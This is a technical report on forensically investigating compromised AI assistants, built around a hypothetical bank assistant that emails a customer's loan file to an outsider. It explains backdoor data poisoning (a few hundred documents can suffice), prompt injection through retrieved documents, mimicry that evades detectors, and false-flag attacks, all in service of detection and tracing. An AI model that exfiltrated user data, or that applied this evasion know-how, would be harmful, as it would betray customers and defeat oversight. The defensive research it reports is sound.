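The Rank-based Uniformity Test takes one answer from the API and typically 100 from the trusted copy for each prompt, then ranks the API's answer among them by its probability under the trusted copy. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this test did not reliably distinguish 8-bit copies from the originals. They also showed that a dishonest provider can defeat a simpler test, based on average token probability, by adjusting the temperature. A provider that can recognise test queries could serve the right model only for those queries.

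These tests also can't check which model was running in the past, because a query sent on day 45 reaches only the model running that day. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that providers' silent updates can make past behaviour impossible to reproduce. They list attestation of the model version as an open problem for investigators who have only inputs and outputs.

### Inferring lineage without records

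An investigator who has a weight file but no record of its origin can check for a fingerprint. The developer may have planted one, for example by training the model to give an odd fixed answer to a secret question. A matching answer is strong evidence that the file descends from that developer's model, but a different answer is only weak evidence against it, because further training or an output filter may have suppressed the fingerprint.

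An investigator who has the weight files of both the running model and the recorded one can compare them directly. Simple comparisons are easy to evade, since somebody can reorder a network's internal units without changing its answers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the hypothesis that two models began training from separate random weights. The test measures how similar the models are, then shuffles one model's units many times and measures again after each shuffle. If the models are unrelated, the original order should match no better than the shuffled ones, and the chance of it beating all of 999 shuffles is 1 in 1,000.

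The researchers tested all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair, including models that had been fine-tuned at length. A second test, designed to withstand deliberate reordering, detected that Meta had made one Llama model by cutting down a larger one, but it gives no exact probabilities. Neither test would detect a model trained from scratch on another model's answers, because the two models started from separate weights.

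### Swapped weights on day 40

The bank should first compare the hash that server 3 recorded with the hash of version 4. If the server was attested and computed the hash at start-up, a match makes a swap very unlikely. Without attestation, the bank also needs a replay, because whoever swapped the file may have controlled the program that wrote the hash.

For the replay, the bank feeds the recorded context, the email call and the reply to a trusted copy of version 4, with temperature 0.2 and seed 8841, and calculates the gap for each token. If the gaps are near zero throughout, including at the outsider's address, version 4 would have written the same email. The bank then doesn't need swapped weights to explain the email, and can look for the cause in the context or in a poisoned example in version 4's training data.

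A large gap at the address is harder to interpret, because it could come from swapped weights or from a prompt or document missing from the recorded context. The bank can replay other conversations that server 3 handled that day. Large gaps in those as well would suggest a different model or different settings. If the gaps are small, the model might still be one that misbehaves only on a trigger, and the bank would have little evidence beyond one short email. Karvonen and colleagues caution that single tokens typically carry too little signal for a reliable decision.

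If the intruder's weight file survives in a backup, the bank could try to find out whether whoever made it had access to version 4. An independence test alone wouldn't settle this, because any model built from the same public base model would also test as related. The bank would have to check whether the file differs from the public base in the same way version 4 does.

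## Detecting a compromise from the records

The bank replayed the day 40 conversation because it already knew about the email. Other compromises go unnoticed unless software searches the records for signs of them while the assistant is running. There are four main kinds of sign.

| Alarm | Fields it needs | Compromises it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with an approved hash or version | Hashes of the loaded weights, final prompt and tool list; the approved hashes | Poisoned examples that entered before approval, hostile documents, stolen accounts |
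| Rule over events | Order of events, source of each text, type of data read, recipient | Attacks that fit no rule, text with a wrong source label |
| Departure from normal use | Past records of times, volumes, devices and tool calls | Attacks that resemble normal use, or that began before the records did |
| Pattern in a provenance graph | Links showing what each program or tool call read, wrote and passed on | Steps that no capture point recorded, attacks that imitate normal patterns |

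### Mismatches and rules

Comparing hashes takes little compute and rarely gives a wrong answer about whether something changed. If the bank's server compared its hashes with the approved list at every restart and every prompt change, it would flag swapped weights or an altered system prompt within seconds, unless someone had tampered with the server program. Most mismatches would probably come from engineers who released something without updating the list. The bank can also hash its tool descriptions, which would expose a rewritten description but not new code behind an unchanged one.

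A rule that checks logged events can catch attacks that leave every approved file intact. Errico and colleagues discuss what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. The bank could set an alarm for any session in which the assistant reads text from an outsider, reads customer data and then sends a message outside the bank. Each step is routine on its own. Chen and colleagues describe a hijacked coding agent whose logs contain only tool calls that seem legitimate.

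On day 40 this rule would work only if the retrieved documents had the right label. If the bank marked its whole support library as trusted, a hostile document in it would not set off the alarm. Even with correct labels, the rule would fire whenever a customer wanted papers sent to an adviser. The bank could reduce these false alarms by ignoring recipients that the customer has used before. The rule would miss a swapped model that emailed the file without reading any outside text.

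Rules that look for particular commands are easier to evade. *SoK* (2026), a review of intrusion detection on ordinary computers, cites an analysis of public rules written in Sigma, a common format for sharing detection rules. The analysis found that small changes to a command got past many of the rules.

### Departures from normal use

Software can learn what is normal from past records, so operators don't have to write rules by hand. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) does this for AI agents, using only the tool calls and results that a network gateway has logged. The software learns the usual order of tool calls from past traces. A language model then summarises the conditions for each sequence, for example that a patient with knee pain is sent to orthopaedics. The software raises an alarm if a new trace has an unfamiliar order or doesn't fit the conditions.

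The detection method was tested on two simulated agents, one for directing patients to clinics and one for company purchasing, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces each. With the best of five language models, it found 96% of the abnormal clinic traces and 93% of the abnormal purchasing ones. In an exercise at a technology company, it found 132 of the 140 abnormal sequences that the company's own testers had planted.

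Some attacks look normal in every session and become visible only across many accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of distilling its Claude models without permission. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, and developers routinely do it with their own models. By Anthropic's count, the three companies had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was roughly 670 exchanges per account, which need not look strange for a business customer.

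Anthropic's example of the prompts is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. A single prompt like this seems harmless. The pattern appeared when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing to connect the accounts and attribute the campaigns. One reseller of access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed in requests from unrelated customers, which made detection harder.

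A hash check would have found nothing, because nobody had changed the model. Checks on individual accounts would probably have missed the pattern too. Anthropic's account doesn't include a false-alarm rate, and outsiders can't check the attribution without the logs. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar allegation about DeepSeek to a US House committee.

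### Patterns in a provenance graph

Provenance-graph intrusion detection began on ordinary computers. The detector builds a graph of programs, files and network connections, usually learns from a period of normal activity, and scores new nodes or edges by how unusual they are. It raises an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold. The graph puts each event in context. Many programs open network connections, but few do so just after being downloaded and reading a password file.

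Researchers mostly test these detectors on recordings of staged attacks from DARPA, the US defence research agency. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) retested several detectors on four of these datasets and set every threshold without using the test data. For comparison, it added a simple allowlist that flags any program whose name or path did not appear in the training data.

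The allowlist had the best F1 on all four datasets. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the attack and most of its alarms are right. On one dataset, 88% of the alarms from Velox, a learned detector, were right, but it found less than 1% of the attack's processes, so its F1 was 0.007. Those few alarms might be enough to start an investigation, but they would reveal little of the attack.

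Guerra and colleagues' own detector scored 0.25, close to the allowlist's 0.27, on the dataset with the most complete descriptions of programs and files. With a lower threshold it scored 0.62, but an operator would not have known in advance to choose that threshold. They acknowledge that an allowlist misses attackers who use programs already on the machine. At the bank, the assistant sent the file with its approved email tool, so a list of known programs would not have helped.

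Detectors perform worse on real companies' computers. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five published detectors on data from two commercial security services. The table compares an attack they staged on a clean Windows machine with a real one, in which intruders used a cloud server to mine cryptocurrency. Each cell gives the share of malicious nodes the detector flagged, then the share of harmless nodes it flagged.

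| Detector | Staged attack | Real mining attack |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | 73%, 45% | 39%, 51% |
| Flash | 26%, 5% | 0.4%, 4% |
| Orthrus | 2%, 0.01% | 0.03%, under 0.01% |
| Kairos | 95%, 12% | 2%, 52% |
| Nodlink | 81%, 36% | 86%, 19% |

Nodlink did best on the mining attack because the intruders' encoded commands looked unlike normal ones. It also raised 39,830 false alarms for one server in one day. When detectors were trained on one machine and tested on another, their AUC scores fell by an average of 27%, and when they were moved between Windows and Linux, by an average of 38%. On a computer whose user did something new every day, three of the five detectors flagged over 23% of nodes although there was no attack. Some of the false alarms came from activity that was rare in the training data, and others from new activity or from changed file names and addresses.

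An attacker who knows about the detector is harder to catch, because they can make their activity resemble normal activity. *SoK* cites a study in which this technique, called mimicry, evaded every graph-based detector tested without weakening the attack. Newer detectors reportedly have some resistance, but a high detection rate against attackers who weren't trying to hide is weak evidence that a detector will catch those who are.

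### Graphs of an agent's tool calls

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and co-authors, 2026) applies provenance graphs to AI agents. For each argument of a tool call, such as an email's recipient, the graph records the value, where it came from, and whether the agent copied, derived or generated it. A classifier trained on labelled normal and hijacked runs then allows the call, blocks it or leaves it undecided. The system checks undecided calls against an allowlist of known recipients, accounts and similar values, and uses a language model to compare any that remain undecided with the user's request.

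On 5,380 recorded runs of seven agents, Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of successful attacks and allowed 96.4% of normal runs. It did worst for the coding and shopping agents, which often have good reason to use values from untrusted pages. The agent itself reports where each value came from, so Agent-Sentry also searches the untrusted text for the value in case the agent has wrongly attributed it to the user. Agent-Sentry does not cover attacks that only change the agent's written answer, because they involve no tool call.

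These tests replayed recorded attacks, so they don't show how much accuracy would fall if attackers adapted to the detector. *AGATE* (2026), which tests a similar defence on 153 attack records, identifies two difficulties for checks that compare content. An agent may rewrite a value before using it, which hides the match with its source, and it may reuse outside content for legitimate reasons.

### Why most alerts are false

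Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when compromises are rare. Suppose a large provider handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are compromised. Its detector catches 95% of compromised sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

True alerts: 100 × 0.95 = 95

False alerts: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Share of alerts that are true: 95 / 10,095 ≈ 0.9%

An analyst would have to check about 106 alerts to find one real compromise. At five minutes each, the day's alerts would occupy about 105 people full-time. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) states that a system becomes almost unusable at a far lower volume, once false alarms exceed hundreds per day.

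The agent detectors have false-alarm rates much higher than 0.1%. Agent-Sentry blocked 3.6% of normal runs. At that rate, this provider would block about 360,000 normal sessions a day. TraceAegis's clinic results imply a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Its precision (the share of alarms that are right) was 97%, but the published figures are consistent with a test in which half of the traces were abnormal. If 100 sessions in 10 million were compromised, precision would fall to about 0.03%.

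### Joining signals

Suppose the provider adds a second detector with the same error rates and investigates only the sessions that both flag. If the detectors make their errors independently, the result is:

True alerts: 100 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90

False alerts: 9,999,900 × 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10

Nine in ten alerts are now true, although five more compromises go undetected. But real detectors often make the same mistakes. A customer on holiday who logs in from a new phone in a foreign country and asks for something unusual would set off both a login alarm and a behaviour alarm. The number of false alerts depends on how often the second detector flags harmless sessions that the first has flagged. The table assumes that the true alerts stay at 90.

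| Chance that the second detector repeats a false alarm | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 10 | 90% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2% |

Missed attacks can also be correlated, since an attacker who makes a session look ordinary may evade both detectors. The best signals to combine therefore come from different capture points and respond to different things. The bank could combine the login system's record of a new device with the source of the recipient's address, then use a replay check for the sessions that remain. Two detectors that both react to unfamiliar names would add little to each other. The bank should still act on a hash mismatch alone, because a mismatch is rarely a false alarm and the other detectors may not react to the same compromise.

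*Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) gives some evidence that combining signals improves detection on provenance graphs. Its detector combines several views of the same graph. On DARPA data, it found an average of 24.8 malicious nodes with 6.2 false alarms, while the next-best system found 7.2 with 136.5. All the views depend on the same log, so a missing or false entry could distort all of them.

### Triage with language models

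Triage means sorting alerts by how urgently they need review. Much of this work is repetitive. In one count by Xiao and colleagues, Nodlink's false alarms on the mining server came from only 321 distinct entities, such as programs that had run many times. Grouping similar processes and having an analyst check one from each group reduced the work by about two thirds without any language model.

Language models can also interpret the contents of an alert. In a single example, Xiao and colleagues gave a model the encoded commands from the mining attack, and it decoded them, recognised a known mining script and extracted the address of the attackers' server. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues argue in *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) that AI agents could make provenance analysis practical where human effort and slowness have held it back, but this is a position paper without measurements.

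A language model that receives only a detector's alerts inherits the detector's mistakes. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) reports that an earlier system, which wrote attack reports from parts of a provenance graph, needed several rounds of validation and a filter for invented details. The paper's own system, ANCHOR, also gives the model information about the network's normal activity and the validated findings so far, and it got better results with the same model. A learned description of normal behaviour also helped in TraceAegis's tests, where DeepSeek-V3 found 96% of the abnormal clinic traces with the description and 78% without it, and was slightly more precise with it. *CyberClear* (2026) proposes a stricter check, in which one agent reconstructs the attack from the logs and another tries to reproduce its steps in a real environment.

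A model that triages alerts may have to read text written by the attacker, which could include instructions aimed at the model. Agent-Sentry limits this risk by consulting its language model on only 3.1% of decisions and giving it short excerpts marked as data. The model checks whether values come from a command rather than from ordinary content. If a document in the bank's library contained an instruction to send all loan files to a certain address, the model would probably block the email. It might well allow the email if the document were a convincing but fake list of advisers, because the customer had asked for the papers to go to an adviser.

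## Tracing a compromised model back to the data or update responsible

If a replay on a trusted copy of version 4 reproduces the day 40 email, even without the retrieved documents, the bank has good reason to suspect the approved weights. It then needs to find out which fine-tuning run introduced the behaviour and which training examples caused it. It should start by testing the stored versions, which takes far less work than examining the data.

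### Halving the range of versions

Suppose the bank saved 16 checkpoints in each of its four fine-tuning runs, 64 in all. The downloaded base model behaves well, but checkpoint 64, the released version 4, does not. The bank replays the conversation on checkpoint 32 with the email tool disconnected. If that checkpoint tries to send the file to the outsider, the first bad checkpoint is between 1 and 32. Otherwise, it is between 33 and 64. Each further test halves the remaining 32 candidates, so the bank finds the first bad checkpoint in six tests. Software developers call this bisection and use it to find the change that introduced a bug. Searching N versions takes about log₂ N tests, so a thousand versions would take about ten.

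If the first bad checkpoint is number 37, it belongs to the run that produced version 3. If that run used 20,000 conversations once each, the model trained on 1,250 of them between checkpoints 36 and 37, and the bank can identify those conversations from a record of the data order.

Bisection works only if the bank can test for the behaviour and the behaviour persists once introduced. An operator who has only a customer's complaint may not know a backdoor's trigger phrase, and bad checkpoints will then pass the test. The bank is less likely to have this problem because its trace contains the whole context, including any trigger phrase in it. But the assistant chooses its words partly at random, so a bad checkpoint may behave normally in some replays. If it misbehaves in 30% of replays, ten replays will miss it 2.8% of the time, and twenty will miss it 0.08% of the time. A single miss sends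 the search into the wrong half of the remaining checkpoints.

Later training can weaken a backdoor, so checkpoint 37 might be bad and checkpoint 50 good. With only 64 checkpoints, the bank could test them all.

Some failures appear only when two changes combine. Suppose the training for version 3 taught the model to send files to a certain email address, but the assistant had no email tool until revision 8 of the tool list. If the bank tests each checkpoint with the tools it originally had, the first to fail will be the first with an email tool, and the bank will blame the tool. If it tests every checkpoint with the current tools, it will trace the failure to version 3. The bank should run both tests, which requires the old configurations as well as the old weights.

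### How few poisoned examples there may be

The first bad checkpoint can also come well after the first poisoned example. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a backdoor starts working once a model has trained on a certain number of poisoned documents. The 1,250 conversations before checkpoint 37 may therefore contain only the last few poisoned examples, so the bank should search earlier conversations too.

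A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text.

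Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When the researchers planted a backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B that made it comply with harmful requests, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, so a bank can't rely on more clean data to offset poisoned data.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex one, such as emailing files in a particular situation, takes more examples. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports a later fine-tuning experiment that also needed few examples. Backdoors were planted in code-completion models with 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, or 140 for one type of attack.

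Suppose a contractor added 50 poisoned conversations to the 20,000 for version 3. An employee who read 200 conversations at random would have a 61% chance of seeing none of the poisoned ones. Even if the employee did read one, it might look like an ordinary request for loan papers.

### Poison Forensics

The first system built for this search dates from 2022 and works on classifiers, models that assign a label to an image or a file. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, start from one recorded mistake and clear groups of innocent training examples until only the poisoned ones remain:

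1. The investigator supplies the input that the model misclassified, the wrong label, the model and its training data.
2. For each training example, the software computes a gradient that indicates how the weights would change if the model forgot it. It does this by replacing the correct label with a "no knowledge" answer that gives every label the same probability.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the examples into two groups with similar gradients.
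4. The software fine-tunes a copy of the model to forget one group and retain everything else. This is a rough form of unlearning, which means removing the effect of training examples without training again from the beginning.
5. It runs the recorded input through the copy. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong label as the original was, the forgotten group is innocent.
6. The software sets that group aside and repeats the process from step 3 on the rest, until it can't clear any more examples.

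The condition in step 5 is:

ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y)

F is the original model, F⁻ is the copy, x is the recorded input and y is the wrong label. The loss ℓ is low when a model is confident in that label. In one test, the loss was 0.09 for the original, 0.02 after the copy unlearned an innocent group of training data, and 6.91 after it unlearned a poisoned group. Removing innocent data strengthens the attack slightly because poison makes up a larger share of the remaining data.

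In nine combinations of attack and dataset, precision was 98.4 to 99.8%, and recall (the share of the poisoned examples that the system found) was 96.8 to 99.9%. A trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours on a machine with one GPU. The examples the system missed seem to have contributed little to the attack. In one test, removing them lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08%, whereas removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned examples lowered it by 1.02%.

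The researchers also tried to defeat their own system. They disguised poisoned examples as clean ones, added harmless examples to blur the boundary between the groups, split the poison into two clusters, and combined two attacks. The paper states that the most effective countermeasure reduced precision and recall by less than 4%, but its detailed results show precision falling from 99.8% to 94.1% when they added 10,000 harmless examples. With that many added, the attack worked only 21% of the time.

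These results don't carry over to language models. Several of the attacks poisoned 10% of the training data, a share tens of thousands of times larger than in Souly and colleagues' biggest models. When Gao and colleagues ran Poison Forensics on their code-completion models, it missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack. They argue that clustering fails because attackers write poisoned code to look ordinary. Poison Forensics competes with their own method, but it did poorly in nearly all of their 24 tests.

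### Searching for data that resembles the output

CodeTracer traces unsafe generated code back to poisoned training files without needing gradients. A language model first describes the unsafe code that a user has reported, ignoring variable names and formatting. A search program then picks the 500 training files with the most similar code, and the language model judges whether each one has the same unsafe behaviour. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, and each report took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33 to trace. It also traced backdoors whose parts were spread over several files, each harmless on its own.

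Gao and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0.00, but that figure is rounded. In one test, CodeTracer flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files. Only 20 files were poisoned, so about two thirds of the flagged files were clean. The flags are still a great help to someone who has to review the files, but they would be a poor basis for an accusation.

The bank could do the same by searching its training conversations for emails to unfamiliar advisers. This would work only if the poisoned conversations resembled the day 40 email.

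### Scoring each example's influence

Influence methods instead estimate what each training example did to the model. The classic formula is:

I(z → e) = ∇ℓ(e)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here e is the bad output, z is a training example, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the error, as in FG-Trac's contribution scores. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradients change. It corrects for some weights being more sensitive than others. A positive score predicts that the bad output would have been less likely without z.

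For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody computes it in full. Many methods approximate it or leave it out. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts the uncompressed gradient of a model this size at 25.1 GB. Storing one for each of the bank's 20,000 conversations would take about 500 terabytes, so investigators usually recompute gradients from the weights and the data.

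Li and colleagues tested six existing influence methods on models with 7 or 8 billion weights. In the backdoor test, 250 of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples (5%) were poisoned. Of the 100 examples that each method ranked highest, between 2.5% and 10% were poisoned, so the methods did little better than picking at random. This is partly because short answers produce larger gradients than long ones, and partly because the effect of a single example is spread thinly over billions of weights.

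Their alternative, RepT, compares the model's internal activity. For each example, it makes a list of the numbers inside one layer at the end of the prompt and a gradient showing how those numbers should change to begin the answer. The score is the cosine similarity between the lists for z and e, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. In the backdoor test, at least 99.9% of RepT's top 100 were poisoned.

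The table gives each method's running time and the share of its top 100 examples that were harmful, in a related test with 250 harmful examples among 5,000. An adapter has far fewer weights to examine than the full model. LESS is an older method that compares compressed gradients.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, adapter only | Llama 2 70B, adapter only | Llama 2 7B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 20.1 hours, 11% | Out of memory | Out of memory |
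| LESS | 0.56 hours, 85% | 4.8 hours, 38% | 140 hours, 28% |
| RepT | 0.37 hours, 99.9% | 5.0 hours, 98.5% | 0.43 hours, 99.8% |

RepT's results are impressive, but the planted examples in these tests closely resembled the bad outputs. In the backdoor test, for instance, both contained the same trigger. Tracing is much harder when training on one subject causes harm in another. For example, fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give malicious advice on topics unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment.

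In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tried to trace a model's harmful answers back to insecure code in its training data. They left out the Hessian, used only the last four blocks of the network and compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers, so they could process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They then scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 similar but secure ones by how well their gradients matched those of the harmful answers. The scores separated insecure from secure examples with an AUC of 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model.

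An AUC of 0.865 means that a random secure example outranks a random insecure one 13.5% of the time. If the bank's 50 poisoned conversations were as hard to find, about 2,700 clean ones would rank above a typical poisoned one. With an AUC of 0.604, about 7,900 would. Scores like these could help an investigator decide what to read first or help a developer filter a large dataset, but they couldn't identify the 50 conversations.

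### Tracing a participant in federated learning

In federated learning, several organisations train one model without pooling their data. If ten banks did this, each would train a copy on its own customers' conversations and send only the change in the weights, called an update, to a central server. The server averages the updates, sends out the new model and starts another round. An investigator has no common dataset to search, so they have to work out which participant sent the poisoned updates.

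A server that has kept the updates can estimate each participant's responsibility for a bad output e:

Rₖ = −Σₜ ∇ℓ(θₜ, e) · Δₖ,ₜ

θₜ is the shared model at the start of round t, and Δₖ,ₜ is the update from participant k, scaled by its share in the average. If the update moved the weights in a direction that made the bad output more likely, it adds a positive amount to the score. This is the same idea as influence scoring, applied to participants instead of examples.

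Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, present FLForensics as the first system for this purpose. It starts from an input that the finished model has misclassified. They found that defences during training often do poorly when participants' data differ a lot or many participants are malicious. Tracing probably faces a similar difficulty, since an honest bank with unusual customers also sends unusual updates. *UTrace* (2024) deals with poisoning in collaborative learning where the data must stay private. Some federated systems encrypt the updates so that the server learns only their sum, which makes the formula above useless.

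### Which records each method needs

| Method | Records needed | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection | Weights of every version or checkpoint, with the matching configurations; data order | The interval in which the behaviour appeared |
| Poison Forensics | Final weights, training data and settings, the recorded mistake | A group of training examples, in classifiers |
| CodeTracer | Training data, the recorded prompt and output | Files that resemble the output |
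| FG-Trac's influence scores | Checkpoints and training data | Examples that pushed the model towards the output |
| RepT, and Reddy and colleagues' method | Final weights, training data, the bad outputs | A ranking of examples |
| Federated traceback | Every participant's updates and the shared model in each round | A participant |

All of these methods need the bad output, and all except bisection and federated traceback also need the training data itself. If the bank had deleted the conversations and kept only their hashes, it could confirm that a suspicious file was in the dataset, but it couldn't search the dataset for suspicious files.

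Most of these methods would fail if the base model were poisoned, because the bank has none of that model's training data. Bisection would at least show that the behaviour was there before the first fine-tuning run.

### Repairing the model

The quickest repair is to roll back to an earlier version. The bank should choose one from before the first poisoned example, even if later versions behaved well. A checkpoint trained on 90 poisoned conversations may pass every test and still need only a few more to start misbehaving.

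Retraining from that point without the poisoned examples is more thorough. When Gao and colleagues removed the files that CodeTracer had traced, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. The search may not have to find every poisoned example. If it found 90% of 250, 25 would remain, well below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But nobody knows how many poisoned examples it takes to make a model email a customer's file, so the bank would have to test the new model by replaying the day 40 conversation many times. It would also have to redo version 4, which it built on version 3.

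Unlearning could save some of that work, but it is less reliable. Shan and colleagues use it only to test whether a group is innocent. They note that unlearning methods with a provable guarantee take a lot of computation and get worse as the number of examples to forget increases. Continuing to train on clean data may not remove the backdoor either. Souly and colleagues did this for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

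If the backdoor came from the base model, the bank would do better to start again from a different one, since the bank's fine-tuning may not remove it.

### Blaming the wrong source

A trace ends at a training example, and the bank will want to know who supplied it. Baggili and Behzadan recommend examining the dataset's modification history to identify deliberate changes and the people responsible. Even a small error rate in tracing matters, because it can put innocent contributors under suspicion. In a test with 5,000 poisoned images, Poison Forensics had a precision of 99.5%, which implies that it also flagged about 25 clean images. Those could have come from 25 different people.

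Someone could also try to mislead the investigation. Shan and colleagues warn of "false flag" attacks, in which an attacker crafts a mistake so that the system traces it to an innocent supplier. CodeTracer is vulnerable to fabricated reports because it assumes that users report honestly. Both papers recommend that a person review the result. The bank has some protection because it can compare a complaint with its own trace of the conversation.

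Before accusing the contractor, the bank could retrain version 3 twice, once without the contractor's 50 conversations and once without 50 random ones. If the behaviour disappears only in the first case, and repeating both runs gives the same result, those conversations very probably caused it. Somebody else could still have added them using the contractor's account, in which case the record of who added them would be wrong.

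Finding the data that caused the harm also doesn't prove that anyone intended it. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of a public dataset whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers, and models trained on the rest were harder to manipulate. The removed examples included failed tool calls and arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 chosen examples, none of them harmful in content, raised the success rate of attacks on a model to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones. Many of the chosen examples were lists and maths questions, whose writers had probably done nothing wrong.

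## Tracing a harmful action back to the input responsible

If the day 40 email doesn't appear when the bank runs the replay without the retrieved documents, something the assistant read must have contributed to it, not just the weights. The bank starts from the call to the email tool, which contained the outsider's address, and works backwards through the trace. Before the call, the model had read system prompt revision 19, the tool descriptions, the conversation with the customer, three passages from two documents, and the loan file. Each of these inputs has its own history. Somebody edited the documents, somebody filled in the "adviser" field of the loan file, and somebody used account 208 to write the messages.

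The provenance graph can only identify inputs as candidate causes, because a language model can use any earlier text when it computes a word. Investigators of ordinary computers call a similar problem dependency explosion. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), who propose a design called *HANSARD* for investigating systems of several AI agents, argue that the problem is more severe for agents. They would treat all the text from one source as one unit and choose which units to test using measures that need little computation, such as shared wording. In their view, only removing a unit and replaying the run can support a claim that the unit caused the action.

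### Removing and replacing inputs

For each test, the bank changes one input, replays the run with the email tool disconnected, and counts how often the assistant tries to email the outsider. Replacing an input is often better than deleting it. Deleting the system prompt would change the assistant's behavior in many ways, so the bank should restore revision 18 instead. It should replace a suspicious passage with an ordinary one of the same length, because context length can itself affect a model's output probabilities (Wang, Geng and colleagues, *AttnTrace*, 2025).

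| Change in the replay | What to investigate if the email stops |
|---|---|
| An ordinary passage in place of a retrieved one | Who wrote or edited that document |
| System prompt revision 18 in place of 19 | Who made the edit, and from which account |
| A blank "adviser" field in the loan file | Who filled it in, and from which account |
| An earlier model version, with the same context | A trigger in the context that activates a backdoor |

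An input can cause a harmful action even when nothing is wrong with it. Deleting the customer's request would stop the email every time, but a customer may have a good reason to ask for loan papers. The bank also can't tell from the replay whether the customer or a thief typed the request, so it needs the login records.

Ten replays per test leave considerable uncertainty. If the email appears in none of them, the true rate at which it appears could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.

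With three passages, the bank can test all eight combinations in 80 runs, at ten replays each. If the assistant had read 200 passages, removing each in turn would take 2,000 runs. If a single passage was responsible, the bank could instead use a halving search like the one for checkpoints, removing half the remaining passages in each round. That would take about eight rounds, or 80 runs.

Both searches fail if two passages could each have triggered the email on their own, because removing only one leaves the other to trigger it. A halving search that puts back the passages it has ruled out can end on a passage that played no part, and one that leaves them out will find only one of the two that triggered the email.

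The opposite problem arises when two passages cause the email only in combination, for example when one tells the assistant to send loan papers to the "partner adviser" and the other gives the address. Testing each passage alone would then suggest that neither was responsible.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, handle both cases. The investigator adds the passages to an empty context one at a time, in many orders, and averages how much each passage raises the probability of the email. If either of two passages is enough to produce the email, whichever comes first raises the probability from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each averages 0.5.

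| Situation | Effect of removing one passage | Effect of one passage alone | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either passage is enough | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The email needs both | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The drawback is computing time, since 200 passages have far too many possible orders to try. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports that even 20 random orders took 1,876 seconds per output in one test on long documents, and describes a faster method.

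### TracLLM and AttnTrace

TracLLM applies Shapley values to groups of passages. With 200 passages and its standard setting, it works as follows:

1. Divide the passages into eight groups of 25.
2. Score each group by how much it raises the probability of the recorded output.
3. Keep the five highest-scoring groups and discard the others.
4. Split each remaining group in half and repeat from step 2, until there are five single passages.

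This takes about six rounds. TracLLM also averages only the largest 20% of the increases for each group, because a passage that works together with another adds nothing in orders where the other hasn't yet appeared. On the same long documents, TracLLM took 404 seconds and was about as accurate as Shapley values with 20 orders.

AttnTrace avoids most of this work by reading the model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model processes a later one. The investigator gives the model the context followed by the recorded output. A passage's score is the average attention that the output pays to the passage's five most-attended tokens:

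e = (1/5) Σ attention(token → output)

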